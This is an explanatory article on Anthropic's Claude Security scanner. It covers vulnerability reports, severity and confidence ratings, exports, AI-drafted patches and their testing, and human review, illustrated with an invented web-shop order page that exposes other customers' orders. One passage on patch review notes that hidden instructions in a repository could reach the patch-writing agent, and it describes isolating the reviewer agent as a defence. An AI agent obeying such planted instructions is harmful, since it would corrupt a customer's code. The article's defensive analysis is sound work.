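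The hardest step is to show that no other code compares the order's owner with the logged-in customer. A verifier can cite the lines where the order number enters and where the database uses it, but it has no line to cite for a missing check. It can only search every place where the check could reasonably be, including any shared login library. If that library is in a repository Claude can't read, the verifier can't tell from the code whether the check exists.

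A live test would settle most of it. In a test copy of the shop, the verifier could create two customers, place an order as one and request it as the other. Eugene Yan of Anthropic described a similar test in a conference talk, summarised in AI Engineer's *Using LLMs to Secure Source Code* (2026), using a made-up order service that had an injection flaw instead. The verifier received only the location of the suspected flaw, sent a request to a running copy and got customers' personal data back. Such a result is better evidence than two agents agreeing, but the test copy must behave like the real shop. A copy without the company's login gateway might show a flaw that customers could never reach.

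Even then, the test can't show what the shop intended, and the invoice page's ownership check is only a clue to that. If the shop sells to companies, it may want colleagues to see each other's orders, and a test with two employees of the same company would then show the page working correctly.

Claude can sometimes find a clearer statement of intent in the repository. Anthropic's example code includes a practice program with deliberate vulnerabilities, and Claude may dismiss them all because the program's source file is labeled as a demonstration. Anthropic considers this correct, since the vulnerabilities are real but nobody needs to fix them. The order page has no such label, so someone at the shop may have to say who should be allowed to see an order.

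## What a vulnerability report contains

The dashboard in the February 2026 preview showed each finding with a severity rating, a confidence rating and a suggested patch. Anthropic included the confidence rating because source code alone is often not enough to assess a flaw. On a later product page, Anthropic promised that the two ratings would give teams a "short, ranked list", but did not explain how Claude weighed one against the other.

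By the April beta, findings also covered the likely impact of an attack and how to reproduce it. After the October rebuild, reports were longer and had a fixed set of fields.

### What each field is for

The table lists the main fields Anthropic documented for the hosted version in December 2026. The right-hand column gives ways a reviewer might use them.

| Field | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|
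| Category | The kind of flaw, with its number in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of software weaknesses | Grouping similar findings |
| Location | One or more files and line ranges, sometimes in several repositories | Opening the right code |
| What Claude found | A description of the flaw and why it matters, sometimes with a diagram of the attack path | Deciding who should look at it |
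| Evidence | The code Claude cites, with the branch and commit it scanned | Checking the claim against the code |
| How the attack works | How an attacker would reach and exploit the flaw | Trying the attack on a test copy |
| Why Claude believes it | The exploit scenario, its preconditions and its impact | Looking for a wrong assumption |
| How to fix | Guidance on removing the flaw | Starting on a patch |
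| History | Every change to the finding, newest first | Seeing what has happened since the scan |

A finding also has a title, a severity rating, a status, the date Claude found it and the name of the person who has taken it on, if there is one. Once someone resolves the finding, the report also includes the reason.

The commit matters because the code may change after the scan. If a developer adds ten lines to the top of a file, the report's line numbers for that file will be off by ten, and a reviewer who looks only at the current file may think Claude invented the problem.

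Claude writes both the finding and the explanations, so a mistaken report can still be persuasive. The evidence is easier to check than the explanations because anyone can open the cited lines. Checking the preconditions also helps, since a false positive often depends on one wrong assumption, such as that outsiders can reach a page only staff can open.

### How Claude rates severity

Claude rates how exploitable a flaw is in the customer's own code, not how dangerous its category sounds. Anthropic defines four levels.

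| Level | Criteria | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Anyone can exploit the flaw over the network, without a login, a victim's action or special conditions, and can both read and change data | Strangers can run their own code on a public server |
| High | The impact is serious, but the attacker needs a login or a victim's action, or can do only partial damage | A logged-in attacker can read and change data through SQL injection |
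| Medium | The impact is limited, and there is one realistic precondition, such as a login | A logged-in attacker can use SQL injection to see only a few harmless fields |
| Low | The impact is limited, and the attacker needs a login or a nearby position on the network, plus conditions they can't control | An attacker on a nearby network learns a secret by timing thousands of requests |

In SQL injection, an attacker's input becomes part of a database command. It appears at two levels in the table. The attacker needs a login in both cases, but the harm they can do differs.

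The code may not show how much harm a vulnerability could cause. Suppose a pharmacy and a stationery shop use the same software, which lacks an ownership check, and each order contains only a number and a list of products. At the stationery shop, a stranger learns that somebody bought envelopes, which is probably Medium severity. At the pharmacy, the products could reveal an illness if the stranger can work out whose order it is, so the same flaw could be High. A threat model that describes what the business sells and which data is sensitive lets Claude distinguish the two cases.

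The threat model can also remove a finding. In its May guide for teams building their own scanners, Anthropic notes that SQL injection is critical if anyone can trigger it without logging in, but harmless if the input comes only from a settings file that administrators control. The guide also suggests that the statement "we trust authenticated clients" can eliminate a whole class of critical findings. That assumption may suit an internal tool, but every logged-in customer of the web shop is an authenticated client, so the same assumption there would lead the scanner to dismiss the flaw on the order page.

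Anthropic says users who want to change a severity rating can edit the threat model, or explain in the project's chat why an attack wouldn't work and ask Claude to update it. This takes more thought than picking another level from a menu, but the correction can improve later findings.

The four severity levels leave some cases unclear. A flaw that shows a little harmless data to anyone, without a login, has limited impact but no precondition, so it fits none of them exactly. The definition of Critical is also narrow, because the attacker must be able to change data as well as read it. On a public dashboard of flaws that Claude found in open-source software, Anthropic (2026) lists as critical a flaw in the publishing program Ghost that let anyone read the database without logging in. Taken literally, Claude Security's criteria would make that flaw High, so a team that deals only with Critical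 findings could delay fixing a serious data leak.

### Whether the ratings run too high

The same open-source project provides some evidence of how Claude's severity ratings compare with people's. Anthropic records up to three ratings for each flaw. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), Claude gives the first before any outside review, a security firm may give the second, and the software's maintainers may give the third.

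Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's severity ratings with the maintainers' about five months into the project. Among findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3% critical or high. The maintainers therefore rated at least 44% of Claude's critical or high findings below high. VulnCheck, Garrity's employer, also reports that Anthropic acknowledged that Claude's ratings were higher than those from outside manual reviews.

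The comparison doesn't show how often Claude rates a flaw too low, because Anthropic prioritizes critical and high findings when it sends findings out for review. It also doesn't test the hosted version, where customers can correct the threat model. Garrity suspected that Claude had rated the flaws without detailed instructions from an expert, but couldn't confirm it because Anthropic hadn't published the individual scores behind each rating.

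In its May guide, Anthropic gives two reasons why models overrate flaws. They may not know which inputs an attacker controls, and they may not see defences outside the code, such as a firewall. The guide recommends that the model first write down answers to six questions:

- Can an attacker reach the code from outside?
- Does the attacker's input arrive unchanged?
- What else has to be true for the attack to work?
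- Does the attacker need to log in?
- Can the attacker change data or only read it?
- How many people or systems would the attack affect?

The model should choose a rating only after that. Otherwise it may rate a finding critical because of the words "SQL injection" and then fit the details to that rating. Anthropic hasn't said whether the hosted version works this way, but a reviewer can use the preconditions and impact in each report to ask most of the same questions.

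### A report on the order page

A report on the web shop's order page might look like this. The details are invented, but the fields are the same as in the hosted version.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Customers can open other customers' orders |
| Severity | High |
| Category | Broken access control (CWE-639) |
| Location | pages/orders.py, lines 2–6 |
| Status | Open, found 3 December 2026 |
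| What Claude found | The page fetches an order by its number and never compares the order's owner with the logged-in customer. |
| Evidence | pages/orders.py, lines 2–6; database/orders.py, lines 2–4; pages/invoices.py, lines 8–10. Branch main, commit 4f2a91c. |
| How the attack works | A customer logs in, opens /orders/123 and changes the number to see other people's orders. |
| Why Claude believes it | The attacker needs only a customer account. Orders contain names, home addresses and purchases. The page can't change them. The invoice page checks ownership, and neither the login code nor the database settings do so for orders. |
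| How to fix | Return a "not found" error unless the order belongs to the logged-in customer. |
| History | 3 December 2026: finding opened |

Under the published criteria, this flaw is High because the exposed data is sensitive but the attacker needs a login and can't change anything. The login is a weak barrier because anyone can register. Even without it, the flaw would not be Critical, because the attacker could still only read data.

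The May guide would lead to a different rating. As a starting point, it suggests medium for any flaw that requires a login, and it tells teams to adjust the thresholds to their own systems. A company that runs its own scanner alongside Claude Security could therefore get two different ratings for the same flaw, even if both tools analyzed it correctly. The company would have to choose one scale before comparing the results.

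### Confidence is a separate question

Severity describes how bad a flaw would be, while confidence describes how likely it is to exist. If Claude can't read the shop's login library, which might contain the ownership check, its confidence in the order-page finding should be low. The severity is still High, because the flaw would expose customers' home addresses. By contrast, Claude could be almost certain that an error page reveals which version of a program the shop runs, though that does little harm.

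Someone who knows the login library should look at the first finding soon, before anyone spends time on a patch. The second can wait, although nobody doubts it. A single combined score might put both in the middle of the list and hide why they need different responses.

A confidence rating is only Claude's assessment of its own work. One team quoted in the May guide found that the model was often overconfident unless it had something to check its conclusions against. Anthropic hasn't said in its announcements how often findings at a given confidence level are real. A team would need to know this before using the rating to decide which findings to skip.

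It isn't clear whether the hosted version still shows a confidence rating. Anthropic said on 21 August that every hosted finding came with one. But the help page's field list for the rebuilt version has no confidence field in either the late October or the December edition, and the product page mentions only severity ratings and suggested fixes. None of these pages explains the difference. The plugin's report still includes confidence, according to Anthropic's December documentation.

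Despite the omission, findings may still include a confidence rating. Anthropic's short plugin listing also leaves confidence out of its description of a finding, although the plugin's documentation includes it. A customer can check by opening a finding. If the rating is missing, the "Why Claude believes it" paragraph may help reviewers, but they can't use it to sort a hundred findings.

### Moving findings into other tools

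Security teams often track flaws from several scanners in one system, so they need to export findings from Claude Security. In the April beta, users could export a project, a scan or a single finding as a CSV file for spreadsheets or as Markdown text. They could also set up webhooks, which sent automatic messages to tools such as Slack or Jira when a scan finished or a new finding appeared.

Tenable, whose security software collects reports of flaws from many sources, has published instructions for importing the CSV file. The file had ten columns, including title, description, severity, CWE number, file path and line. It had no column for confidence or for how the attack works, but it linked to the full finding. Those links presumably stopped working when Anthropic retired the earlier version in November, so teams that kept only the CSV files may have lost the reasoning behind old findings.

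Importing the file could also make an open flaw look fixed. Tenable recommends a mode that treats each new file as the complete list of findings and marks any earlier finding missing from it as fixed. If a team exported only the results of a second scan, and that scan missed the order page, Tenable could report the page's flaw as fixed even though nobody had fixed it.

For the rebuilt version, Anthropic names three ways to export findings and no longer mentions CSV or Markdown among them:

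- The API lets a customer's own programs read findings, resolve or reopen them, and manage projects. Each access token has the same permissions as the user who created it.
- The connector lets Claude and Claude Code do some of the same work in a conversation, such as listing findings or marking one as resolved. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking AI models to other software.
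- Webhooks announce new findings, but no longer report when a scan finishes.

The move to the new version could break existing connections to other tools. Moved findings received new IDs and dates, so a tracking system may import them again as new flaws. Most webhooks received a new signing secret, which the receiving system uses to confirm that a message is genuine. A system that checks signatures rejects the messages until someone updates the secret, and Claude Security drops them after a few retries. Slack webhooks kept working, but a team that relied on another tool and missed this change might think the lack of messages meant there were no new findings.

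The plugin writes its results to a dated folder on the user's machine. Anthropic lists four files:

- a Markdown report for people to read, which gives each finding a short ID such as F1
- a JSONL file with the same findings, one per line, for the user's own programs
- a SARIF file, a standard format that GitHub and many other security tools can import
- a revision stamp that records the commit, the scan effort, how thoroughly the checks ran and whether the scan included uncommitted changes

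If a user drafts a threat model after a scan, the plugin can add a fifth file. This file records whether each finding's preconditions are met, not met, or not shown in the sources Claude read. For the order page, it might show that the public can create accounts.

These files need careful handling because an attacker could use a good vulnerability report as instructions. The plugin configures Git to ignore the results folder so that developers don't accidentally publish it with their code. Some packaging and deployment tools don't apply this setting, so Anthropic advises users to move the folder elsewhere before running them. In a public repository, review comments from the plugin's GitHub Actions job can reveal a flaw before anyone has fixed it. Anthropic recommends scanning in a local session instead if the findings need to stay private.

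## How patches are drafted and tested

The "How to fix" field in a report only gives advice, which somebody still has to turn into code. Since the launch, Anthropic has given several different accounts of how much of that work Claude does.

According to Anthropic's launch post, users of the February 2026 preview inspected suggested patches in the dashboard and approved the ones they wanted. Anthropic's April description sounds less finished, with Claude generating "instructions for a targeted patch" that users could open in Claude Code on the web. In the setup guide for that version, Anthropic describes a button that opened a session for a single finding, where Claude studied the flaw in context and produced "a potential patch". But on an undated product page from before the October rebuild, Anthropic promises a targeted patch for each finding, already on a branch ready for review as a pull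 request, with the changed lines visible in the dashboard.

In the rebuilt version, the user clicks "Fix" on a finding, and a Claude Code session opens to fix that vulnerability. Customers without Claude Code in the cloud copy a prompt into their own Claude Code instead. Anthropic says on its late 2026 product page that every finding includes a recommended patch, but the fields it lists on its December help page include only written guidance. Most likely, the scan produces the advice, the session produces the code, and Anthropic calls both a patch on the product page. A team with 50 findings should probably plan to run 50 sessions to produce the patches.

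One model may find a flaw and another may fix it. When Anthropic moved hosted scans to Claude Mythos 5 in August, fix sessions kept using whichever models the customer's organisation had available in Claude Code. A less capable model may therefore write the patch, although it can start from Mythos 5's finding.

Anthropic hasn't published which checks Claude runs on a patch during a fix session. Claude Code can run a project's tests, so a developer can at least ask it to do that. Claude also rechecks a finding when the flagged code changes, as part of the hosted version's fix tracking. If a team fixes the order page by changing something else, such as a database setting, it may have to mark the finding as fixed by hand.

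### How the plugin drafts and reviews a patch

The plugin's procedure is much better documented. In the December 2026 version, the user picks "Suggest patches" from the plugin's menu, or types a request such as "fix finding F3", and chooses which findings to address. The project must use Git, and Anthropic tells users to commit or set aside all their changes before the scan if they want patches. The plugin can still use a report after new commits if the commit it describes remains in the branch's history. Otherwise, the plugin offers a new scan.

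Claude drafts each patch in a scratch copy of the repository, which should leave the developer's files untouched. An agent can still edit the real files by mistake, so Anthropic advises running `git status` afterwards to check for changes.

A second agent, independent of the one that wrote the patch, then reviews it. This agent runs the project's tests when it can, and reads the changed lines for any new problem they might introduce. It has to vouch for three things:

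- The patch addresses its one finding.
- The patch introduces no new vulnerability.
- The program otherwise behaves as it did before.

If the reviewer can't vouch for all three, the user gets a short note explaining why, instead of a patch. Patches that pass go into a folder beside the report. Finding F3, for example, gets a patch file, F3.patch, and a note, F3.md, that explains the change and gives the exact command for applying it. The plugin never applies a patch automatically. Anthropic recommends a separate pull request for each patch, so that developers can review and test it on its own.

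Anthropic describes the reviewer as an "adversarial panel" of agents in its plugin listing, but the documentation mentions only one agent. A panel might catch more problems, though agents running on the same model could share a misunderstanding, as they can when verifying findings.

How much the review proves depends largely on the project's tests. If they need a payment service that isn't available on the developer's machine, the reviewer may only be able to read the code. Even if every test passes, that mostly supports the third condition. The existing tests presumably passed while the vulnerability was there, so passing again doesn't show that the patch removed it. Showing that takes a new test or another attempt at the attack, and Anthropic's documentation doesn't mention the reviewer doing either.

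Anthropic's example code for teams that build their own scanners includes a set of instructions, called *patch*, for the agent that writes the fix. The agent must trace the flaw to its root cause and search for other places with the same mistake. It then makes the smallest change that fixes them all and adds a test that should fail on the old code and pass on the new. It must also reread its patch as an attacker would, looking for an input that gets around it. If it finds one, it starts again from the root cause.

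The reviewer in this example code sees the location, the type of flaw and the changed lines, but not the finding's description or the author's reasoning. This is partly a defence against prompt injection. Hidden instructions in a repository could find their way into the description of a finding and influence the agent that writes the patch, but they can't reach the reviewer by that route. (The reviewer does read the source code, so some risk remains.)

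The example code has two modes. In the first, a program builds the patched code and repeats the original attack. In the second, both agents only read code, so nobody has run even the new test when the patch arrives. Every patch from the second mode is labeled "static_review_only", whether or not the reviewer accepted it.

Anthropic hasn't said how closely its products follow these instructions. But *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, an undated Anthropic page about its security products, says Claude Security takes several of the same steps: finding the root cause, looking for the same flaw elsewhere, and writing a small patch with a test.

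### A patch for the order page

A fix session might produce this patch for the web shop. The lines marked with a plus sign are new, and the rest are unchanged.

```diff
 @app.get("/orders/<int:order_id>")
 @login_required
 def show_order(order_id):
     order = find_order(order_id)
+    if order is None or order["customer_id"] != current_user.id:
+        abort(404)
     return jsonify(order)
```

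The page now compares the order's owner with the logged-in customer and returns a "not found" error if they differ. The check "order is None" handles order numbers that don't exist. Without it, the page would crash on those numbers but return "not found" for other people's orders, so a customer could work out which numbers were real.

The patch also makes the page return an error, instead of an empty answer, when an order doesn't exist. This is almost certainly harmless, but it would affect a program that relied on the empty answer. Even with a two-line patch, it takes judgement to decide whether the code's behavior is "otherwise unchanged".

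The patch has a more serious problem if the shop also lets customers print receipts:

```python
@app.get("/orders/<int:order_id>/receipt")
@login_required
def show_receipt(order_id):
    order = find_order(order_id)
    return render_template("receipt.html", order=order)
```

The receipt page has the same flaw, and the patch doesn't fix it. Another customer can still open /orders/123/receipt and read the name, address and purchases. A developer who repeats the attack from the report, by opening /orders/123 as another customer, will see it fail and may conclude that the problem is solved.

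A test that covers both pages would catch this. Here Ana places an order and Ben tries to open it:

```python
def test_strangers_cannot_open_an_order():
    order_id = place_order(customer="Ana")
    log_in("Ben")
    for page in ["/orders/{}", "/orders/{}/receipt"]:
        reply = get(page.format(order_id))
        assert reply.status_code == 404
```

The test fails at the first page when run on the original code. With the patch, it gets past the first page but fails at the receipt. The test would still miss a third page that its author had forgotten, so the search for similar code matters as much as the test.

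It is safer to put the ownership check in a new function for the two customer pages and leave find_order unchanged. Adding the condition to the database query in find_order would fix both pages at once, but if the page where staff look up customers' orders uses the same function, staff could then open only their own orders.

It isn't clear whether the plugin's reviewer would object to the first patch. In its May guide, Anthropic suggests treating the same missing check on two pages as two findings if each page needs its own fix. By that rule, the patch addresses its one finding. If the scan missed the receipt page, the patch could meet all three conditions even though strangers could still read every order.

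The same problem occurs with real vulnerabilities. *PATCHEVAL* (2025), a benchmark of AI-written patches, includes a flaw whose official fix strengthened checks on both the program's global settings and its settings for the alerting service OpsGenie. Every model and agent in the benchmark failed to fix the flaw because they all left out the check on the global settings.

### Four checks, from cheapest to hardest

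Anthropic's May guide recommends testing a patch in four steps. The last column applies them to the shop.

| Check | What it catches | On the order page |
|---|---|---|
| Build the program and run the new tests | Code that doesn't work | The patch uses abort, but the file never imports it |
| Repeat the original attack | Patches that don't stop it | Ben can still open Ana's order |
| Run the existing tests | Patches that break something or block too much | Staff can't open Ana's order |
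| Have a new agent attack the patched code | Incomplete patches | Ben can open Ana's receipt |

The second check alone seems to make a large difference. A penetration tester, someone companies pay to attack their systems, told Anthropic that Claude's patches were sometimes good and sometimes bad until the tester had the model repeat the attack on the patched code. The third check addresses what another team called its most common failure. Its patches were usually as restrictive as possible, so they stopped the attack but also cut connections that other services needed.

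Anthropic gave similar advice in March, after a project with Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that an agent producing patches needs a reliable way to verify at least that the vulnerability is gone and that the program still works as intended. They built tools that tried to trigger the original bug after each proposed fix and separately ran the test suites. This greatly improved the patches, but they say they can't guarantee that every patch that passes is ready to merge. They recommend reviewing such patches as strictly as those from any other outside author.

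The fourth check takes the most work because an attacker, human or AI, has to devise a new attack. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2026) measured how much this check adds, using 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs. One agent built a working attack, another wrote a patch that stopped it, and the first then tried to get past the patch with a different attack on the same flaw. It succeeded in 41% of runs, and the next patch had to stop the new attack too.

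The researchers then tested the finished patches against a separate set of attacks that the agents had never seen. Of the attacks that the official fixes also stopped, Claude Code blocked 78.1% in a single pass, while the system with repeated rounds of attack blocked 84.7%. The system's lead was larger on attacks that the official fixes had missed, where it blocked 62.5% and Claude Code blocked 42.1%. The extra rounds help, but a patch that passes them can still be incomplete.

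These figures also show that people write incomplete patches. One of the researchers' examples is plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. An attacker could build an archive that wrote files outside the folder chosen for unpacking. In 2016 the developers added a check that each file's path began with the path of that folder. But if the folder was /tmp/x/target, a file in /tmp/x/target_EVIL also passed the check, so an attacker could still write to a neighbouring folder whose name began the same way. The developers fixed this more than nine years later.

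### How often AI-written patches are correct

Anthropic's researchers wrote the first patches by hand for the vulnerabilities it announced in February, so those patches offer little evidence about the ones Claude writes. Carlini and colleagues describe automated patching as still in development at the company. Around the same time, Anthropic's first bug report to Mozilla included a patch that Claude had written and staff had validated, although Mozilla fixed the bugs independently. People also did much of the work in Mozilla's larger effort that spring. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, over 100 people contributed code, and every bug required care to fix properly.

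Evidence on the patches themselves has to come from outside studies. None of the studies described here tested Claude Security, but several tested Claude Code, which runs both the hosted fix sessions and the plugin.

*Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the order page. The researchers collected 46 real access control flaws from six web applications and built two tests for each, both of which a patch had to pass. The first repeats the attack to check that it no longer works, which they call closure. The second checks that legitimate users can still do everything they could before, which they call preservation.

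Eight language models answering in a single turn repaired 37.68% of the flaws on average. The average rose to 66.03% when the researchers gave the models feedback on patches that failed to apply and helped them find the relevant code. Claude Opus 4.8 did best of these models, at 75.36%, and Claude Code running the same model reached 78.99%. Reading more of the codebase seems to help a great deal, which is encouraging for fix sessions because Claude has access to the repository. One AI-written patch also closed a second flaw that nobody had noticed for over three years.

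Still, the best tool failed about one time in five. The true failure rate could be somewhat higher, because Liu and colleagues test a patch only against attacks on the reported vulnerability. A patch that misses the receipt page might pass, depending on how the report described the flaw and which requests the test made.

Automated tests can also miss changes in what a program does. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports a test of ten combinations of coding tool and model on 63 crashes from 24 open-source projects. Each combination had up to three attempts to patch each crash, and a program checked whether the patch compiled, passed the project's tests and stopped the crash. The team, based at Georgia Tech, then reviewed all 630 results by hand.

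The best combinations fixed about 45 of the 63 crashes correctly, or 71%. But about 20% of their patches that passed every automated check were wrong, as were about 40% of the weakest combination's. The crashes come from the AI Cyber Challenge, held by the US defence research agency DARPA. Results have improved since *SoK* (2026), a review of the competition that used an older Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It fixed 33 of the 63 crashes correctly, and 20 of its 53 patches that passed the checks were wrong. One patch in the review produced the wrong colours at edges because it mishandled neighbouring pixels.

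Team Atlanta sorted the 145 wrong patches by what went wrong and put some in more than one group. The last column gives invented equivalents for the web shop.

| Mistake | Patches | Equivalent on the order page |
|---|---|---|
| Changes or breaks normal behaviour | 55 | Staff can no longer look up orders |
| Treats the symptom, not the cause | 38 | The page hides addresses but still shows strangers' purchases |
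| Adds a check that is too weak | 28 | The page checks ownership only for unpaid orders |
| Trusts the wrong function or type of data | 15 | The page takes the customer's number from the web address instead of the login |
| Chooses the wrong kind of defence | 15 | The shop makes order numbers harder to guess |

The reviewers disagreed about four more. Repeating the original attack would not catch most of the mistakes in the table, and the project's tests would also miss the first one if none of them covered the staff page. Ordinary tests are even less help when a patch keeps the program working but doesn't fix the flaw. In *Why LLMs Fail* (2026), 10.3% of AI-written patches did this, and only 24.8% were fully correct.

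Team Atlanta found that having a model compare patches from several agents and pick one worked at least as well as using the best single agent. Three patches were usually enough. A developer could do something similar by asking a different model for a second patch and looking at where the two differ.

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports the lowest success rates for recent Claude models. The password manager company had Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT-5.5 write 6,480 patches for six recent vulnerabilities in software such as Linux and Chrome. It excluded 400 attempts in which a model appeared to have looked for the official patch. Of the rest, 26.0% fixed the vulnerability cleanly, 20.1% fixed it but changed something else, and 53.9% failed to fix it, added a new vulnerability, or both. 1Password had expected more than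 67% to be clean fixes.

The difference from the 79% in the access control study is large, but 1Password's tasks were harder. 1Password chose vulnerabilities whose fixes involve several files, functions or paths through the code, limited what the models could spend, and deliberately gave some of them wrong information. It acknowledges that these constraints may have reduced the models' performance. The order page needs a much simpler fix, so the access control study is probably a better guide to it.

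The results with wrong information are nonetheless the most relevant to Claude Security. With carefully checked guidance, 31% of the patches were clean, compared with only 15% when the guidance was wrong about the cause or the fix. A fix session also starts from an account of the flaw, written by Claude. If that account identifies the wrong line as the cause, the patch may well repeat the mistake, so a developer who checks the cause before clicking "Fix" could save more time than one who checks only the patch.

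More than a third of the patches that 1Password counted as fixes were also fragile. To fix a flaw in Spring AI, for example, both models often escaped certain characters in the user's input so that the program would treat them as plain text, but kept the unsafe function that processed the input. An attacker might still get through with different input. Responding to the study, Anthropic said that people should run patches to test them, not just read them, and that experts should still do the final review.

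## What human reviewers decide

In its February 2026 launch post, Anthropic set a rule for Claude Code Security's patches: "Nothing is applied without human approval." Goldman explained at the time that applying fixes automatically could be dangerous too. The rule remained in place after the preview. When Anthropic moved hosted scans to Claude Mythos 5 in August, SecurityWeek reported that a person still had to approve any fix before deployment.

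The rule covers the customer's code but not the list of findings. In the rebuilt version, Claude independently marks findings as fixed and keeps dismissed findings closed in later scans. A wrong entry in the list can't break the shop's website, but it can stop people from looking at a flaw that is still there.

### From finding to merged code

Human reviewers must make four decisions before a finding leads to a code change. The table shows these decisions for the order page, where Ben could open Ana's order.

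| Decision | On the order page | What helps to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the finding real? | Can Ben really open Ana's order? | The cited code, or a test with two accounts |
| Is the risk acceptable? | How much harm does it do if he can? | Knowing what orders contain and who can register |
| Is the patch right? | Does it also protect receipts, and can staff still look up orders? | Tests, and a developer who knows the code |
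| Should the team merge it now? | Could it disrupt the shop the day before a sale? | The release plan |

A security engineer can often answer the first question alone, but may not have the authority to accept a risk or the knowledge to judge a change to the order system.

The first two questions are easy to confuse. For example, in November, Anthropic's free scanner for open-source projects, a separate service from Claude Security, sent 45 suspected vulnerabilities to the maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data over the internet. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed 5 of them, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that 3 were not bugs. The remaining report suggested a change that would have introduced the vulnerability the report warned about.

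Claude had found something wrong in 41 of the 45 places, and it disagreed with the maintainers mostly about how much these problems mattered. The maintainers' decisions depended partly on policy, because curl had recently become stricter about calling minor problems vulnerabilities. Another project could have confirmed more of the 41 as vulnerabilities.

### What the code can't show

Source code shows what a program does with a request, but often not who can send one. The shop might run its staff pages on a private network and keep that network's rules in a cloud account that Claude can't read. The code may also not show whether a database holds real customers or test data, or whether the company plans to shut the service down next month.

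These gaps can make a flaw look more or less serious than it is. A missing login check matters less on a page that only five employees can reach, and more on a page that the code calls "internal" but a delivery company's staff can also open.

In its December 2026 help page, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's draft threat model can miss such details, as well as patterns the customer has accepted. A reviewer who dismisses a finding for this reason should also correct the threat model, or Claude may repeat the mistake elsewhere.

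### Roles, dismissals and fix tracking

Each person in a hosted project has one of three roles. The View role lets them read findings, the Triage role also lets them change a finding's status and start a fix, and the Full role adds control over settings and access. Administrators can also let someone view, triage or manage every project in the organisation. They should do this sparingly, since a person who can view all projects may see findings, including attack instructions, for repositories they can't open on GitHub.

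Who can merge a patch depends on the service that hosts the code, not on any of these roles. On GitHub, for example, a team can require a second developer's approval before a merge. Without that requirement, the developer who clicked "Fix" could glance at the patch and merge it, and this would still count as human approval.

A reviewer who dismisses a finding chooses one of four reasons: false positive, accepted risk, duplicate or other. "False positive" is a judgment about the code, but "accepted risk" is a business decision that may stop making sense later. An optional triage note is often worth adding, because the next reviewer can check whether a reason such as "only staff can open this page" still holds.

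If a later scan reports a dismissed issue again, Claude matches it to the earlier finding and keeps it closed. People don't have to keep rejecting the same report, but their mistakes also persist. If the shop accepts the risk on its order page while only staff use it, and then opens the page to customers, the finding stays closed until somebody reopens it. Anthropic's help page mentions no expiry date for accepted risks and no second approval for dismissals, so a team that wants either has to arrange it itself.

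Anthropic has given two accounts of what happens when a fixed flaw returns, for example because a developer accidentally removes the patch. In late October, it said the finding would reopen automatically if Claude found the issue again. According to the December edition, the issue normally appears as a new open finding, and the earlier finding stays marked as fixed unless someone reopens it. Anthropic doesn't explain whether it changed the service or corrected the description.

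If a later scan finds the flaw, the team should see it either way. But a new finding separates the flaw from its history, so a manager would see one flaw fixed and another discovered, and might not realise that the first fix had failed. Reviewers can avoid this by searching the resolved findings for the same file before they start on a new finding.

### Why review becomes the bottleneck

The best figures on how slowly people review Claude's findings come from Anthropic's own work on open-source software. They don't cover customers' use of Claude Security. Anthropic's early October figures were about 6,000 candidates reviewed out of more than 29,000, and both numbers have since grown. The table shows the counts on Anthropic's public dashboard on 2 November and what each one measures, according to Anthropic and the dashboard's glossary.

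| Count | Number | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability Claude produced, before any triage |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that outside security firms examined |
| Confirmed valid | 6,009 | Reviewed candidates that the firms judged real, including duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix |
| Reported | 5,087 | Findings sent to the maintainers of 680 projects |
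| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Findings whose reports the maintainers responded to |
| Patched | 629 | Reported findings that maintainers have since fixed, as far as Anthropic knows |

Outside firms reviewed only 1,862 of the 5,087 reported findings, so these counts don't follow one set of findings from discovery to fix. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, without that review, and warns that they may include false positives, though it describes all 5,087 as vulnerabilities. A patch protects only the people who install it, and the dashboard doesn't count installations.

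Review is slower than discovery. Between the October announcement and the November update, the number of candidate flaws grew by almost 9,000, while the number reviewed grew by only a few hundred, assuming both sources count reviews the same way. Anthropic calls human triage the "rate limiting step", and it has confirmed many flaws that it has not yet had the capacity to report.

Fixing the reported vulnerabilities also takes time. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities and knew of patches for 97 of them (6%). By November, the patched share had doubled to 12%, but the number without a known patch had grown from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

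Critics cite a much lower number of fixes. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that only 217 vulnerabilities had been fixed after seven months. That figure comes from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which counted entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger omits some details until a disclosure period ends, which may explain why the dashboard's total is almost three times as high. Comparing 217 fixes with 37,966 candidates is misleading because most candidates never reached anyone who could fix them.

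According to VulnCheck, the number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600 between September and November. Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate in the ledger as a bug that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, which doesn't fit VulnCheck's suggestion that other people found the flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting. Anthropic says it had already reported many of these duplicates, so some maintainers probably received the same bug twice. Reviewers therefore also have to recognise duplicates.

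To shorten the wait for human review, Anthropic lets open-source projects sign up for reports that no person has reviewed, according to its *OSS Scanner* page. Projects get these reports sooner, but their maintainers have to do the checking.

A company that uses Claude Security starts in a similar position, because its own staff review the findings. If each finding takes an hour, 50 take more than a working week, before anyone reviews a patch. Patches may also have to wait. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a study of pull requests from five coding agents, found that those from Claude Code waited longest for a first human review, with a median of 12.6 hours. The study covers pull requests in general, not only security fixes.

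### How well people catch a bad patch

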